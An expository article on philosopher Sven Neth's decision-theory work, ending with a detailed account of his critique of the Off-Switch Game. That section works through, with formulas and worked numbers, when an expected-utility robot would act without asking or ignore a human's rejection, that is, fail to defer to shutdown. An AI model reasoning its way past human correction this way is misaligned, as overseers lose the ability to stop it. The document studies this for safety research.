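# Sven Neth, philosopher of decision theory at the University of Pittsburgh

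## Neth's career and the route to writing about AI

Sven Neth is a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh who works on decision theory and formal epistemology. Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Formal epistemology uses probability and logic to study what it is reasonable to believe. Much of Neth's work is about agents who lack the perfect rationality that both fields usually assume, or who cannot be sure they will have it.

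AI researchers know Neth mainly for *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), a paper on the Off-Switch Game. In this 2017 model, a robot that is unsure what a human wants always does best by letting the human switch it off. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2017 paper, regards the result as an important step towards provably beneficial AI. Neth accepts the proof but argues that real systems may not meet its assumptions about how the robot reasons and what it can learn. A related paper from 2026 examines the harm that can follow when an AI system, or an institution, maximises a simplified measure of what people value.

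### Posts and training

Neth received a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. The philosopher John MacFarlane lists Neth among his doctoral students for that year in *Dissertation Students*. Neth then moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where the department page listed Neth as an assistant professor in May 2024 and November 2025. A university profile from September 2026 lists Neth as an associate professor of philosophy, so the promotion probably came between November 2025 and September 2026.

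The public record does not give Neth's earlier degrees, any formal training in logic, or the other members of the dissertation committee. In the shutdown paper, Neth thanks MacFarlane, Shamik Dasgupta and Lara Buchak, whose theory of attitudes to risk Neth had worked on since 2019, but thanks for comments on a paper do not establish who was on the committee.

### The basic concepts

A household decision can illustrate the terms that Neth's papers depend on. Suppose someone can hang their washing in the garden or on a rack indoors. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and this person's credence in rain is 0.5. Washing that dries in the sun is worth 10 to them, washing that the rain soaks is worth −6, and washing on the rack is worth 1 whatever the weather. *Expected utility* is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its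 probability. The garden's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, which is higher than the rack's 1, so a person who maximises expected utility hangs the washing in the garden.

Looking at the sky first may change the choice. Suppose the person starts with a credence of 0.4 that there are dark clouds and it will rain, and 0.2 that there are dark clouds and it will stay dry. *Conditionalization* is the rule that on learning E, the new credence in A is the old credence in A given E. A person who sees clouds should therefore raise their credence in rain to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The garden's expected utility then drops below zero, so the rack, with a utility of 1, is the better choice. A clear sky would lower the credence in rain to 0.25 and raise the garden's expected utility to 6. Since the person expects clouds with probability 0.6, looking first has an expected utility of 0.6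 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, against 2 for choosing at once. The difference of 1 is the *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing now.

All this assumes that the person will react to the clouds exactly as conditionalization requires. Someone who knows they tend to panic at a single cloud cannot rely on the sum above. Such a person is a *non-ideal agent*, an agent that violates some standard of perfect rationality or is unsure of meeting it.

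In AI safety, *corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. If a corrigible household robot is carrying the washing to the garden and its owner tells it to stop, it stops, even if it still calculates that continuing would be better.

### The dissertation and the publications

Neth's dissertation, *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023), is about what happens to this apparatus when the agent is not ideal. In Chapter 2 Neth shows how to ascribe credences to people who have some irrational preferences. In Chapter 3 Neth defends sometimes refusing free information, as a teacher does when grading papers without looking at the names. In Chapter 4 Neth argues that an agent unsure of its own future reasoning can rationally make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. In Chapter 5 Neth applies the theory to AI and argues that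 existing ideas for designing beneficial systems assume "an implausibly strong conception of rationality".

Several of the papers listed under Neth's name on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, belong to the same project. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a method for inferring a person's degrees of belief from their choices. "Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude" (2019) extends this method to people who give extra weight to risk, and "Better Foundations for Subjective Probability" (2024) extends it to work with much weaker assumptions about an agent's rationality. "Rational Aversion to Information", which Neth had posted as a preprint by 2023, makes the case for refusing free information.

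Another group of papers concerns inference and evidence:

- "Chancy Modus Ponens" (2019) is an argument that one cannot always infer "probably B" from "probably A" and "if A, then B".
- "A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction" (2023) is a criticism of an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses which a short computer program can express.
- "Accuracy and Infinity" (2023), which Neth wrote with Mikayla Kelley according to the PhilSci Archive's list of Neth's preprints (2025), presses a dilemma on philosophers who allow rational people to start from widely different credences.
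- "Random Emeralds" returns to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why a run of green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green" and not some contrived rival hypothesis that fits the same observations.

Neth's more recent work is largely about value. In "Longtermist Myopia" (2025), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection, Neth and at least one co-author argue that people who care equally about the far future still have reason to decide by near-term consequences. "Variance Normalization and Disagreement" rejects one method for putting different utility functions on a common scale. The recent work also includes the two papers that bear most directly on AI. The shutdown paper came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, and "Against Proxy Optimization" (2026) is about when maximising a simplified measure does harm.

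In June 2026 PhilPeople still listed the papers on information, emeralds, variance normalization and proxies as forthcoming. *Against Proxy Optimization* now has a DOI (a publisher's permanent identifier for an article) from *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, so it has probably appeared online.

### From social choice to AI safety

Neth was writing about automated decisions three years before finishing the dissertation. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth 2020) starts from the observation that automated systems make a growing share of choices for groups of people. Neth wrote it with Kshitij Kulkarni, who was then in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one group decision, normally treats those preferences as fixed, but a system that repeatedly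 chooses for the same people may change what they want.

To represent this, Kulkarni and Neth use a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. In their model, the state is a *profile*, a list of every group member's utility function, and the actions are the options open to the group. Each choice brings an immediate reward and influences what the members will want next.

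Their main idea is to treat the reward function as a ranking: in a given profile, the group prefers x to y if x earns the higher reward. They then adapt a theorem from 1977 to show that four conditions force this ranking to follow the sum of the members' utilities:

- If every member prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on the members' utilities for x and y.
- Swapping the members' utility functions among them makes no difference.
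- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and adding any constant to each person's, makes no difference.

The best policy, on their account, maximises the expected total of such rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

One consequence is that the best policy can override a group's unanimous preference, which a common principle of group choice forbids. Suppose that everyone in a group prefers x to y today, and that x yields a total reward of 20 now but leaves people with tastes that allow only 5 in every later round. Option y yields 10 now and 15 in every later round. If each round counts for nine tenths of the one before, x comes to 20 + 45 = 65 and y to 10 + 135 = 145. The best policy is therefore to choose y. Kulkarni and Neth accept this result. They grant that the principle may suit sequential voting but deny that it suits the pursuit of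 long-run welfare.

The formal argument has a gap where rewards from different rounds are added together. The four conditions settle how the reward function ranks options within one profile, but choosing a long-run policy requires comparing rewards across profiles. A reward function could add a bonus to every option whenever the members have certain tastes. Its ranking within each profile would still follow summed utility, but the policy that maximised it would steer people towards those tastes. Ruling this out would require a further condition. Neth mentions a version of this worry in the shutdown paper, noting that an AI system might have an incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

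The 2020 paper also records that Neth held a Global Priorities Fellowship from the Forethought Foundation, which supported academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources. The fellowship fits an early interest in the long-term effects of AI, but it is weak evidence about motive, and the reason Kulkarni and Neth give is that automated decision systems are spreading.

The dissertation is better evidence of how the later work came about. In its abstract, Neth presents the AI chapter as an "upshot" of the theory of non-ideal agents. On this account, Neth first argued that people can have good reason to avoid information because they doubt how they will use it, and then extended the argument to machines. This does not show whether concern about AI was among the reasons for developing the theory.

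Neth soon discussed the work with the researchers whose result it challenges. In the shutdown paper, he thanks audiences at the seventh annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research centre that Stuart Russell founded. The workshop took place from 16 to 18 June 2023 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, with nearly 200 people attending (CHAI 2023). In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) describes the centre's objective as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", and the off-switch theorem is an attempt at a proof of that kind.

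Two years later, in the published paper, Neth argued that the problem matters even to readers who think existential risk from AI is remote, because being able to switch an AI system off is "a plausible minimal requirement to prevent harm". Neth does not say in the paper how dangerous AI is.

Public discussion of the proxy paper lasted longer. PhilEvents, a calendar of philosophy events, lists a lunchtime talk by Neth at Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science on 14 February 2025, under the broader title "Against Optimization". In the paper's acknowledgements, Neth thanks audiences there and at several later meetings, some for philosophers and some for people who work on AI. The meetings for philosophers included the joint session of the Aristotelian Society and the Mind Association, which the University of Glasgow hosted in July 2025, and a workshop at the National University of Singapore.

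One of the AI meetings where Neth spoke was an agent foundations workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it is for a system to have goals, form beliefs and make decisions, and many people work on it for the sake of AI safety. Neth doesn't give the year of his talk, which could have been at either of two meetings. The announcement *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists one for 3 to 7 March 2025, with 30 to 40 attendees and "bounded decision-making" among its possible topics. Iliad's announcement of the next edition gives the dates as 2 to 6 March 2026.

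The preliminary programme for the Paris workshop, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2026 Europe*, listed a half-hour talk by Neth on 26 February 2026, again titled "Against Optimization". The workshop was part of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), and was about social choice, the subject of the 2020 paper. The organisers were Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday, and their list of suitable topics included corrigibility. Neth thanks Conitzer and Holliday in the finished paper.

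Neth also taught a seminar on AI that spring, where participants discussed the proxy argument. Neth deposited the paper in a public archive on 12 June 2026. Its keywords include "alignment" and "artificial intelligence".

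## Decision theory for agents who are not perfectly rational

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by learning something free before making a choice. The washing example is one instance, since looking at the sky first raised the expected utility from 2 to 3. The general theorem is:

Σ p(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

Here E ranges over the things the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true, and a ranges over the available actions. EU(a | E) is the expected utility of a after the agent conditionalizes on E. The left side is the expected value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now.

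The proof starts with the action that looks best now. Its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each thing the agent might learn, weighted by how likely the agent is to learn it. Hanging the washing in the garden, for instance, has an expected utility of −2/3 given clouds and 6 given a clear sky, which averages to 0.6 × (−2/3) + 0.4 × 6 = 2. Someone who looked at the sky and then ignored it would therefore do as well on average as someone who never looked. Someone who looked and then chose the best action given what they saw would do at least as well, and here does better, because moving the washing to the rack under clouds replaces −2/3 with 1. Learning fails to raise expected utility only when a single action is best whatever the agent learns.

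Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson gave an early version of the argument in 1931, as *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) recounts. None of this means that learning always turns out well, since true information can mislead on a particular occasion. The theorem concerns what an agent can expect beforehand, and it rests on three main assumptions:

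- The information is free. Learning it costs nothing and changes neither the available actions nor the value of their outcomes.
- The agent maximises expected utility, both now and after learning.
- The agent is certain that they will conditionalize.

### Refusing free information

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* keeps the assumptions that information is free and that the agent maximises expected utility, but drops the assumption that the agent is certain to conditionalize. Such certainty requires the agent to give no credence to reasoning in any other way. Actually conditionalizing later is not enough, because the agent has to forecast the value of choosing after learning.

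Neth offers several reasons why nobody should be certain that they will reason correctly in the future. How a person will reason tomorrow is an empirical matter, and a stroke could impair their reasoning. Psychologists have found that people often commit errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that heads on one toss of a fair coin makes tails more likely on the next. Anyone who reads this research has reason to suspect that they make such errors too. An agent who conditionalizes and starts with zero credence in their own failure can never raise that credence, even on learning that they have just taken a drug that impairs reasoning. In a footnote, Neth adds that any physical agent, including an AI system, could malfunction.

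In the grading case from *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, a grader who sees George's name and remembers his A on the first paper may give that A too much weight as evidence about his current paper.

The following figures are invented for illustration and are not Neth's. A grader must give a paper an A or a B. A correct grade is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the grader's credence that the paper deserves an A is 0.6. Without seeing the student's name, the grader gives an A and expects 0.60. Seeing the name would remind the grader of the student's earlier paper, which is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. A strong one should raise the credence to 0.65, and a weak one should lower it to 0.55. An A is the better grade either way, so a grader who was sure to conditionalize would expect 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.60, the same as without the name.

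Now suppose that a grader who sees a weak earlier paper overreacts one time in five and gives a B, which has only a 0.45 probability of being right. After seeing a weak paper, the grader's probability of giving the right grade is then 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53. Looking at the name gives an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.59, so the grader does better not to look.

In this case the name could never have improved the grade, but Neth has another example to show that an agent should sometimes refuse even information that could help. Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin whose bias she does not know. A safe option pays nothing, a modest bet on either side wins or loses $1, and a reckless bet wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first flip, none of these is worth more than $0 to her. If she sees the first flip land heads, her credence in heads on the second should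 rise to 2/3. The modest bet on heads is then worth a third of a dollar, and the reckless one −$2.

Ann suspects, however, that seeing the flip might make her wildly overconfident, so that she takes the reckless bet. If she gives this a probability of ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below 1/7 and negative when it is above. In the paper, the overconfident Ann reaches a credence of 0.9, but the modest and reckless bets tie at that credence. The example therefore needs a slightly higher figure, which doesn't change the threshold.

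Neth defines the value of information for agents like Ann as the expected utility, by her present credences, of whatever she thinks she will choose after learning, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. For an agent who is certain she will conditionalize, this gives the same answer as the usual definition. If she has any doubt, however small, information has negative value in some possible choice. Doubt never makes information more valuable. Both results assume that the agent's departures from conditionalization are unrelated to which action is actually best, which would not be true of a clairvoyant.

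A critic may object that the gambler's fallacy is irrational, so a theory of rational choice should tell people to avoid it, not to plan around it. Neth replies that Ann can suspect her future self of irrationality without being irrational now. If all her friends have committed the fallacy and she thinks she is much like them, a good reasoner would take that evidence seriously. Even if she plans to conditionalize and always succeeds, refusing the information is the right choice given what she knows about herself when she makes it.

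This is a good answer to the question of what Ann should do now. The critic is still right that her policy is second best, because without the doubt she would do at least as well in every choice of this kind. Neth accepts that this could be a reason to conditionalize, but points out that people often cannot change how they will reason later.

A common complaint against rivals to expected utility theory, including Lara Buchak's theory of risk, is that they sometimes allow people to refuse free information. If expected utility theory does so too, as Neth argues, the complaint is much weaker. Neth suggests more cautiously that fear of overreacting may explain why some people decline medical tests or avoid checking their shares every day, though fear of bad news may also explain this.

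### Choices that guarantee a loss

Doubts about one's future reasoning have another consequence that many decision theorists would regard as a sure sign of irrationality. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) introduces the usual view with the example of an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each. If the investor later thinks less of the company and sells at $18, they lose $1,000 but need not have done anything irrational. But if they were certain when they bought that they would be willing to sell at $18 the next day, buying was foolish.

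A *diachronic Dutch book* extends this thought into an argument for conditionalization. It is a series of bets, made at different times, that together lose money whatever happens. If someone announces a rule other than conditionalization for changing their credences, a bettor who knows the rule can offer them bets before and after the evidence arrives that each look fair at the time but together guarantee the bettor a profit. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) notes Bas van Fraassen's point that this argument depends on the announcement. The argument therefore does not apply to someone who intends to conditionalize but suspects that they may fail, because they have announced no other rule.

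In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth argues that such a person could rationally accept a sure loss. A variation on one of Neth's coin examples, with a payment added, shows how. Ann knows that a coin is fair. She can bet on its second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. The bet loses 50 cents on average, so she should decline whatever the first flip shows. But she thinks there is a 0.1 probability that seeing the first flip will lead her into the gambler's fallacy and make her bet. Seeing it would therefore cost her 5 cents on average.

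Suppose someone will show Ann the first flip unless she pays 2 cents. She should pay and then play safe. This leaves her 2 cents poorer however the coin lands. She could have looked, played safe and lost nothing, but for now she can only decide whether to see the flip, and she can't be sure that she would play safe after seeing it.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) defends something closer to the usual view, that falling for a sure loss while understanding exactly what the bettor is doing suggests a degree of irrationality. Ann's case is a counterexample if this applies to every sure loss, since she pays precisely because she understands her situation. Her 2 cents work like an insurance premium, which also leaves the buyer poorer than going uninsured and having no accident would. Ann's flaw is her tendency to misjudge coins, and paying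 is a sensible response to it.

### Credences without perfect rationality

These examples assume that people like Ann have credences. The standard methods of measuring someone's credences assume that the person maximises expected utility. Ramsey's method, for instance, is to find a sure prize that the person values exactly as much as a bet. If they are indifferent between a sure prize worth 3 and a bet that pays 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, their credence in rain must be 0.3. This inference fails if they do not weigh outcomes by probability as expected utility theory requires.

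Real people often do not maximise expected utility. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (preprint 2023), Neth cites an experiment in which Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete offered people two lotteries. One gave a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The other gave a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Most people chose the second, although for any amount, the first gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. Other people, such as someone torn between becoming a doctor and a rock star, cannot rank their options. Neth finds it implausible that such people have no credences. If they had none, decision theory would also be useless as advice, since only those who already maximised expected utility would have credences to apply it to.

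Instead of starting with numbers, Neth starts with comparisons. Suppose that Ann can win a prize if it rains tomorrow, or the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she prefers to bet on rain, she thinks rain more likely than heads. Neth proves that her preferences fix a single credence for every event if they meet these conditions:

- Ann prefers at least one outcome to another.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
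- For any pair of prizes, she can rank all the events that she might bet on, and her ranking is consistent: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- She likes a prize for certain at least as much as a chance of it, and a chance of it at least as much as the certainty of something worse.
- If two bets gain the same extra way of winning, her preference between them does not change.
- If she thinks X more likely than Y, she can divide the possibilities so finely that X still seems more likely than Y combined with any one of the pieces. A long enough series of coin tosses would provide such pieces.

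Dividing the possibilities into cases that Ann thinks equally likely gives her credences numerical values. Suppose there are ten cases, and she thinks rain is at least as likely as three of them together but less likely than four. Her credence in rain is then at least 0.3 and below 0.4. With a thousand cases, the range might narrow to between 0.312 and 0.313. Her exact credence is the limit of these ranges as the number of cases grows.

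Leonard Savage, whose theory Neth builds on, had derived credences from comparisons in much the same way. But Savage required people to rank every option and to obey a principle that leads to expected utility maximisation. Neth's conditions apply only to simple bets with two possible prizes, so Ann can have muddled preferences, or none, about anything more complicated.

This leaves room for useful advice. Suppose that Ann would rather win $1 if a marble from an urn is red than if it is black. She then has to choose between two bets that both pay $2 for a yellow marble, but one also pays $1 for red and the other $1 for black. Neth's conditions allow her to prefer the bet that pays for black. An adviser who knows her simpler preference can tell her that the one that pays for red is better by her own standards.

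The conditions still exclude some people, such as a keen gambler who prefers a chance of a prize to the prize itself, or someone with no view about whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow. The conditions also require that possibilities can be divided ever more finely, so there must be infinitely many of them. Neth admits that the theorem relies heavily on this requirement, but regards it as a condition for measuring credences precisely, not for having them. The theorem assumes far less about people's values than Savage's does, but still requires their judgements of likelihood to be orderly and very fine-grained.

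### The Solomonoff dilemma

Neth has also written about which credences an agent should start with. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general rule for starting credences, which gives more probability to whatever a short computer program can produce. Some of its supporters hope it could be a foundation for artificial intelligence. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (manuscript 2022), Neth argues that the proposal loses one of its main attractions when a reasoner with limited computing power tries to use it.

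The proposal treats observations as a string of 0s and 1s. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given the right program. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string is the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs that make the machine print output beginning with that string, leaving out any program that adds unnecessary digits to another. A program of 10 digits adds about a thousandth to the sum, and one of 20 digits adds about a millionth. After ten zeros, the prior would seem to favour another zero, because a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones.

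The prior has two well-known difficulties. Whether a program counts as short depends on the machine, and on a strange enough machine the program that switches to ones is the shorter one. Also, no algorithm can compute the prior for every string.

Defenders answer both objections. They say the differences caused by the choice of machine disappear with enough data. A translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so the two priors differ by at most a constant factor. If one prior gives an event positive probability, so does the other. A theorem from 1962 then implies that their predictions will almost certainly converge. On computability, defenders say an approximation is good enough. A computer can search for short programs for a limited time and use the best ones it finds.

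Neth argues that these answers conflict, because approximations need not converge. The reason comes from an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, a computer can also produce an endless binary sequence in which each digit is the one the prior makes less likely to come next. The prior never predicts this sequence better than chance and gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

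One approximation can give some probability to a sequence that another rules out, in which case the convergence theorem does not apply. A result that Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 implies that the first approximation must also give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data. Someone who relies on approximations therefore cannot excuse an arbitrary choice of machine by saying that the data will correct it, while insisting on convergence means using priors that no one can compute.

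Neth does not claim that approximations always diverge. Those that rule out the same sequences would converge, and defenders of Solomonoff's prior could allow only these. But they would then have to assume from the start that certain computable patterns never occur, and the prior was appealing because it could learn any computable pattern. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) argues that even the exact prior does not justify a preference for simplicity, because it rests on an assumption about computability.

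One way to avoid the dilemma is to say that the approximations are only tools for calculation, and that the agent's real credences are the exact Solomonoff ones. Neth agrees that this would work if it were possible, but doubts that a human or a machine could have credences it cannot compute. Whether that doubt is right depends on what makes it true that an agent has one set of credences and not another, which Neth leaves open.

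## Why uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee shutdown

### The Off-Switch Game

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, published in conference proceedings in 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed to remove this reason by making the robot unsure of its objective. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what that utility is, and treats the human's decisions as evidence about it.

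In the game, the robot considers an action that would give the human utility U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human's decision. If the human approves, the robot acts and the result is U. If the human rejects the action, which amounts to switching the robot off, the result is 0.

The theorem assumes a rational human, who approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields U when the action is good for the human and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot gives some credence to both possibilities, deferring has strictly higher expected utility than either alternative.

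Neth illustrates this with an example from Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60, so booking has an expected utility of 10. There is a 0.6 probability that she would like the hotel, with an average utility of 30, and a 0.4 probability that she would dislike it, with an average of −20. If Rob asks first, the expected utility is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 higher because asking avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20.

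Asking is still better when Rob is much more confident. If the range runs from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

### Robots that may not value learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to Good's theorem about free information, which requires an agent who maximises expected utility and is certain to conditionalize. Neth's first argument is that a real robot may not meet these requirements, for any of three reasons:

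- The robot may be averse to risk. Designers might want it to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such an agent sometimes refuses information, because it also gives extra weight to the possibility that the evidence will mislead it.
- The robot may have imprecise credences. With little evidence, it might use a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6, instead of a single probability. Agents who dislike this kind of ambiguity sometimes avoid information too.
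- The robot may doubt that it will conditionalize. Conditionalization is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes the travelling salesperson problem, and so is approximating it. With continuous quantities, no algorithm can do it in every case.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that a robot would mishandle a simple yes or no about a hotel. But Neth also expects a sufficiently advanced robot to realise that it could malfunction.

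Even a small doubt about whether it will understand Alice's answer can lead Rob to act without asking. Suppose Alice always answers correctly, but the more confident Rob decides for itself what to do after hearing her. If Rob expects to mistake a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, 2% of the time, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.98 × 45 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 5 = 39.68, while booking at once is worth 40.

This example, however, differs from the original game, in which the human's decision takes effect automatically, so the robot has no updating to get wrong. Deferring to a perfectly reliable human also never turns out worse than the alternatives, so neither risk aversion nor imprecise credences give the robot a reason to refuse. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the first argument applies only if the robot chooses again after hearing the human's answer. That may be the more realistic version, since a robot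 that can disable its off switch can probably also ignore a human who says no.

Even then, risk aversion is unlikely to make Rob book without asking, because asking removes most of the bad outcomes. A very cautious Rob would more likely do nothing, which is a failure to defer but does no harm in this game.

A journal referee suggested not building robots that follow these other decision theories. Neth calls this reasonable but says it has a drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want the systems that act for them to share that sensitivity. The suggestion also does not solve the third problem, because a robot that maximises expected utility can still doubt its own updating.

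### Misleading signals

Neth's second argument is stronger, because it applies to the original game and to a robot that reasons perfectly. Rob may mishear Alice. She may also lie about what she wants, deceive herself or hide her preferences for strategic reasons. Suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. For the more confident Rob, asking is then worth:

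0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking is still worth 40, so Rob does better to book without asking if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Let p be the probability that the human likes the action, G the average gain if so, and L the average loss if not. The two expected utilities are:

- acting: pG − (1 − p)L
- deferring: (1 − ε)pG − ε(1 − p)L

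If acting is better than doing nothing, it is also better than deferring whenever ε is greater than:

(1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L)

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues had already worked out the value of deferring for any belief about U, with separate error rates for good and bad actions. The threshold above is the special case where the two rates are equal.

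| Range of utility for Alice | Booking at once | Asking, with no errors | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

The more confident Rob is, the less error it tolerates. Neth uses this point to answer the complaint that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic, because at any rate above zero, a confident enough robot will act without asking. Designers could try to keep the robot less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for people, and that the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

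They also knew that human error could remove the incentive to defer. One of their examples is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the advantage of deferring is:

σ²R − |μ| × Pr(C)

R is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with U, so it measures how well the decision reflects what is good for the human. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A confident robot has a small σ², which leaves little to offset the harm from mistaken corrections.

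In their model, unlike Neth's, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Suppose that in the hotel example Alice answers at random whenever the hotel is worth between −10 and 10 to her, and correctly otherwise. With the range from −10 to 90, she answers wrongly 10% of the time, yet asking is still worth exactly as much as booking. The 1.2% threshold therefore depends on errors being as common in important choices as in trivial ones. That is plausible when errors come from a bad microphone, and perhaps when they come from lies, but not when they come from ordinary indecision.

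### Why learning and deferring come apart

At an error rate of 2%, Rob should book without asking, even though it meets every condition of Good's theorem. This is because deferring gives Rob information but also takes away a choice, since Rob cannot book after being told no.

Rob would hear a no with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.116. Its credence that Alice would like the hotel should then fall to 0.018/0.116, or about 0.155. Booking would still have a positive expected utility of 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, so Rob would book after either answer. Listening and then choosing freely is therefore worth 40, the same as booking at once, while deferring is worth 39.68.

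In general, acting and deferring have different results only when the human says no. A robot therefore prefers to act without asking exactly when it would expect the action to be good even after the human rejected it. Rob would ignore Alice here even though there is an 84% chance that she really dislikes the hotel, because Rob expects her dislike to be slight.

Another referee objected that a robot should not always defer to someone who may be mistaken. Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally by its own standards, and that its behaviour may look acceptable to others if its starting credences are reasonable. But the same reasoning can look very bad if those credences are strange. The game was attractive because the robot would defer whatever its starting credences were, so designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. Once signals can mislead the robot, its starting credences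 matter, and they are presumably as hard to specify as human preferences.

Neth also discusses a higher-stakes example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The error rate above which the robot should act without asking depends heavily on how much harm it thinks the plan could do. Suppose it is 99% sure that people would like the plan, with a gain of 10 if they do. If it thinks a plan they dislike would mean a loss of 500, it should ask unless the error rate is above about 34%. If it puts that loss at only 5, it should go ahead without asking at any error rate above about 0.5%. A robot that understands the possible harm therefore has a strong reason to ask, and the danger is that a robot will underestimate the harm.

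Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that robots are less likely to resist shutdown because a request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are. A robot that takes the request seriously should raise its credence in disaster, and may then prefer shutdown. On his view, anyone who expects resistance must assume that the robot is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and must defend that assumption. Thorstad refers readers to Neth's paper for criticism of this approach but does not discuss its arguments. The robot's strange starting credences in Neth's paper are a confusion of the kind Thorstad describes. Neth shows that the game allows such credences, but not that they are likely.

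Designers might instead make the robot ignore the possibility of misleading signals. Neth doubts this would always be feasible, and notes that such a robot would do badly at tasks that require an accurate view of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. Few people would want to rely on it for important work.

The remaining objection is that robots may very rarely fail to defer. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the robot's action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough that nobody should assume such failures are extremely unlikely. The second reply puts the burden of proof on those who rely on the theorem, but it leaves open how often robots would refuse to defer, which depends on how confident they are and what kinds of mistakes people make.

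### The dilemma for provably beneficial AI

Neth concludes more generally that any proof that an AI system will be safe needs assumptions about how the system reasons and what it can learn. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, can support an interesting guarantee, but real systems may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove much less. For example, a robot assumed only to maximise expected utility and to be unsure what people want may or may not defer to them.

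Neth allows that a useful guarantee may exist, based on assumptions weak enough to be realistic, but he thinks too little is known about future AI to say. The threshold offers a partial guarantee, since a robot will defer as long as the error rate stays below a certain level. But designers would need to know the robot's credences to use it, and the original theorem was appealing because it did not require this knowledge.

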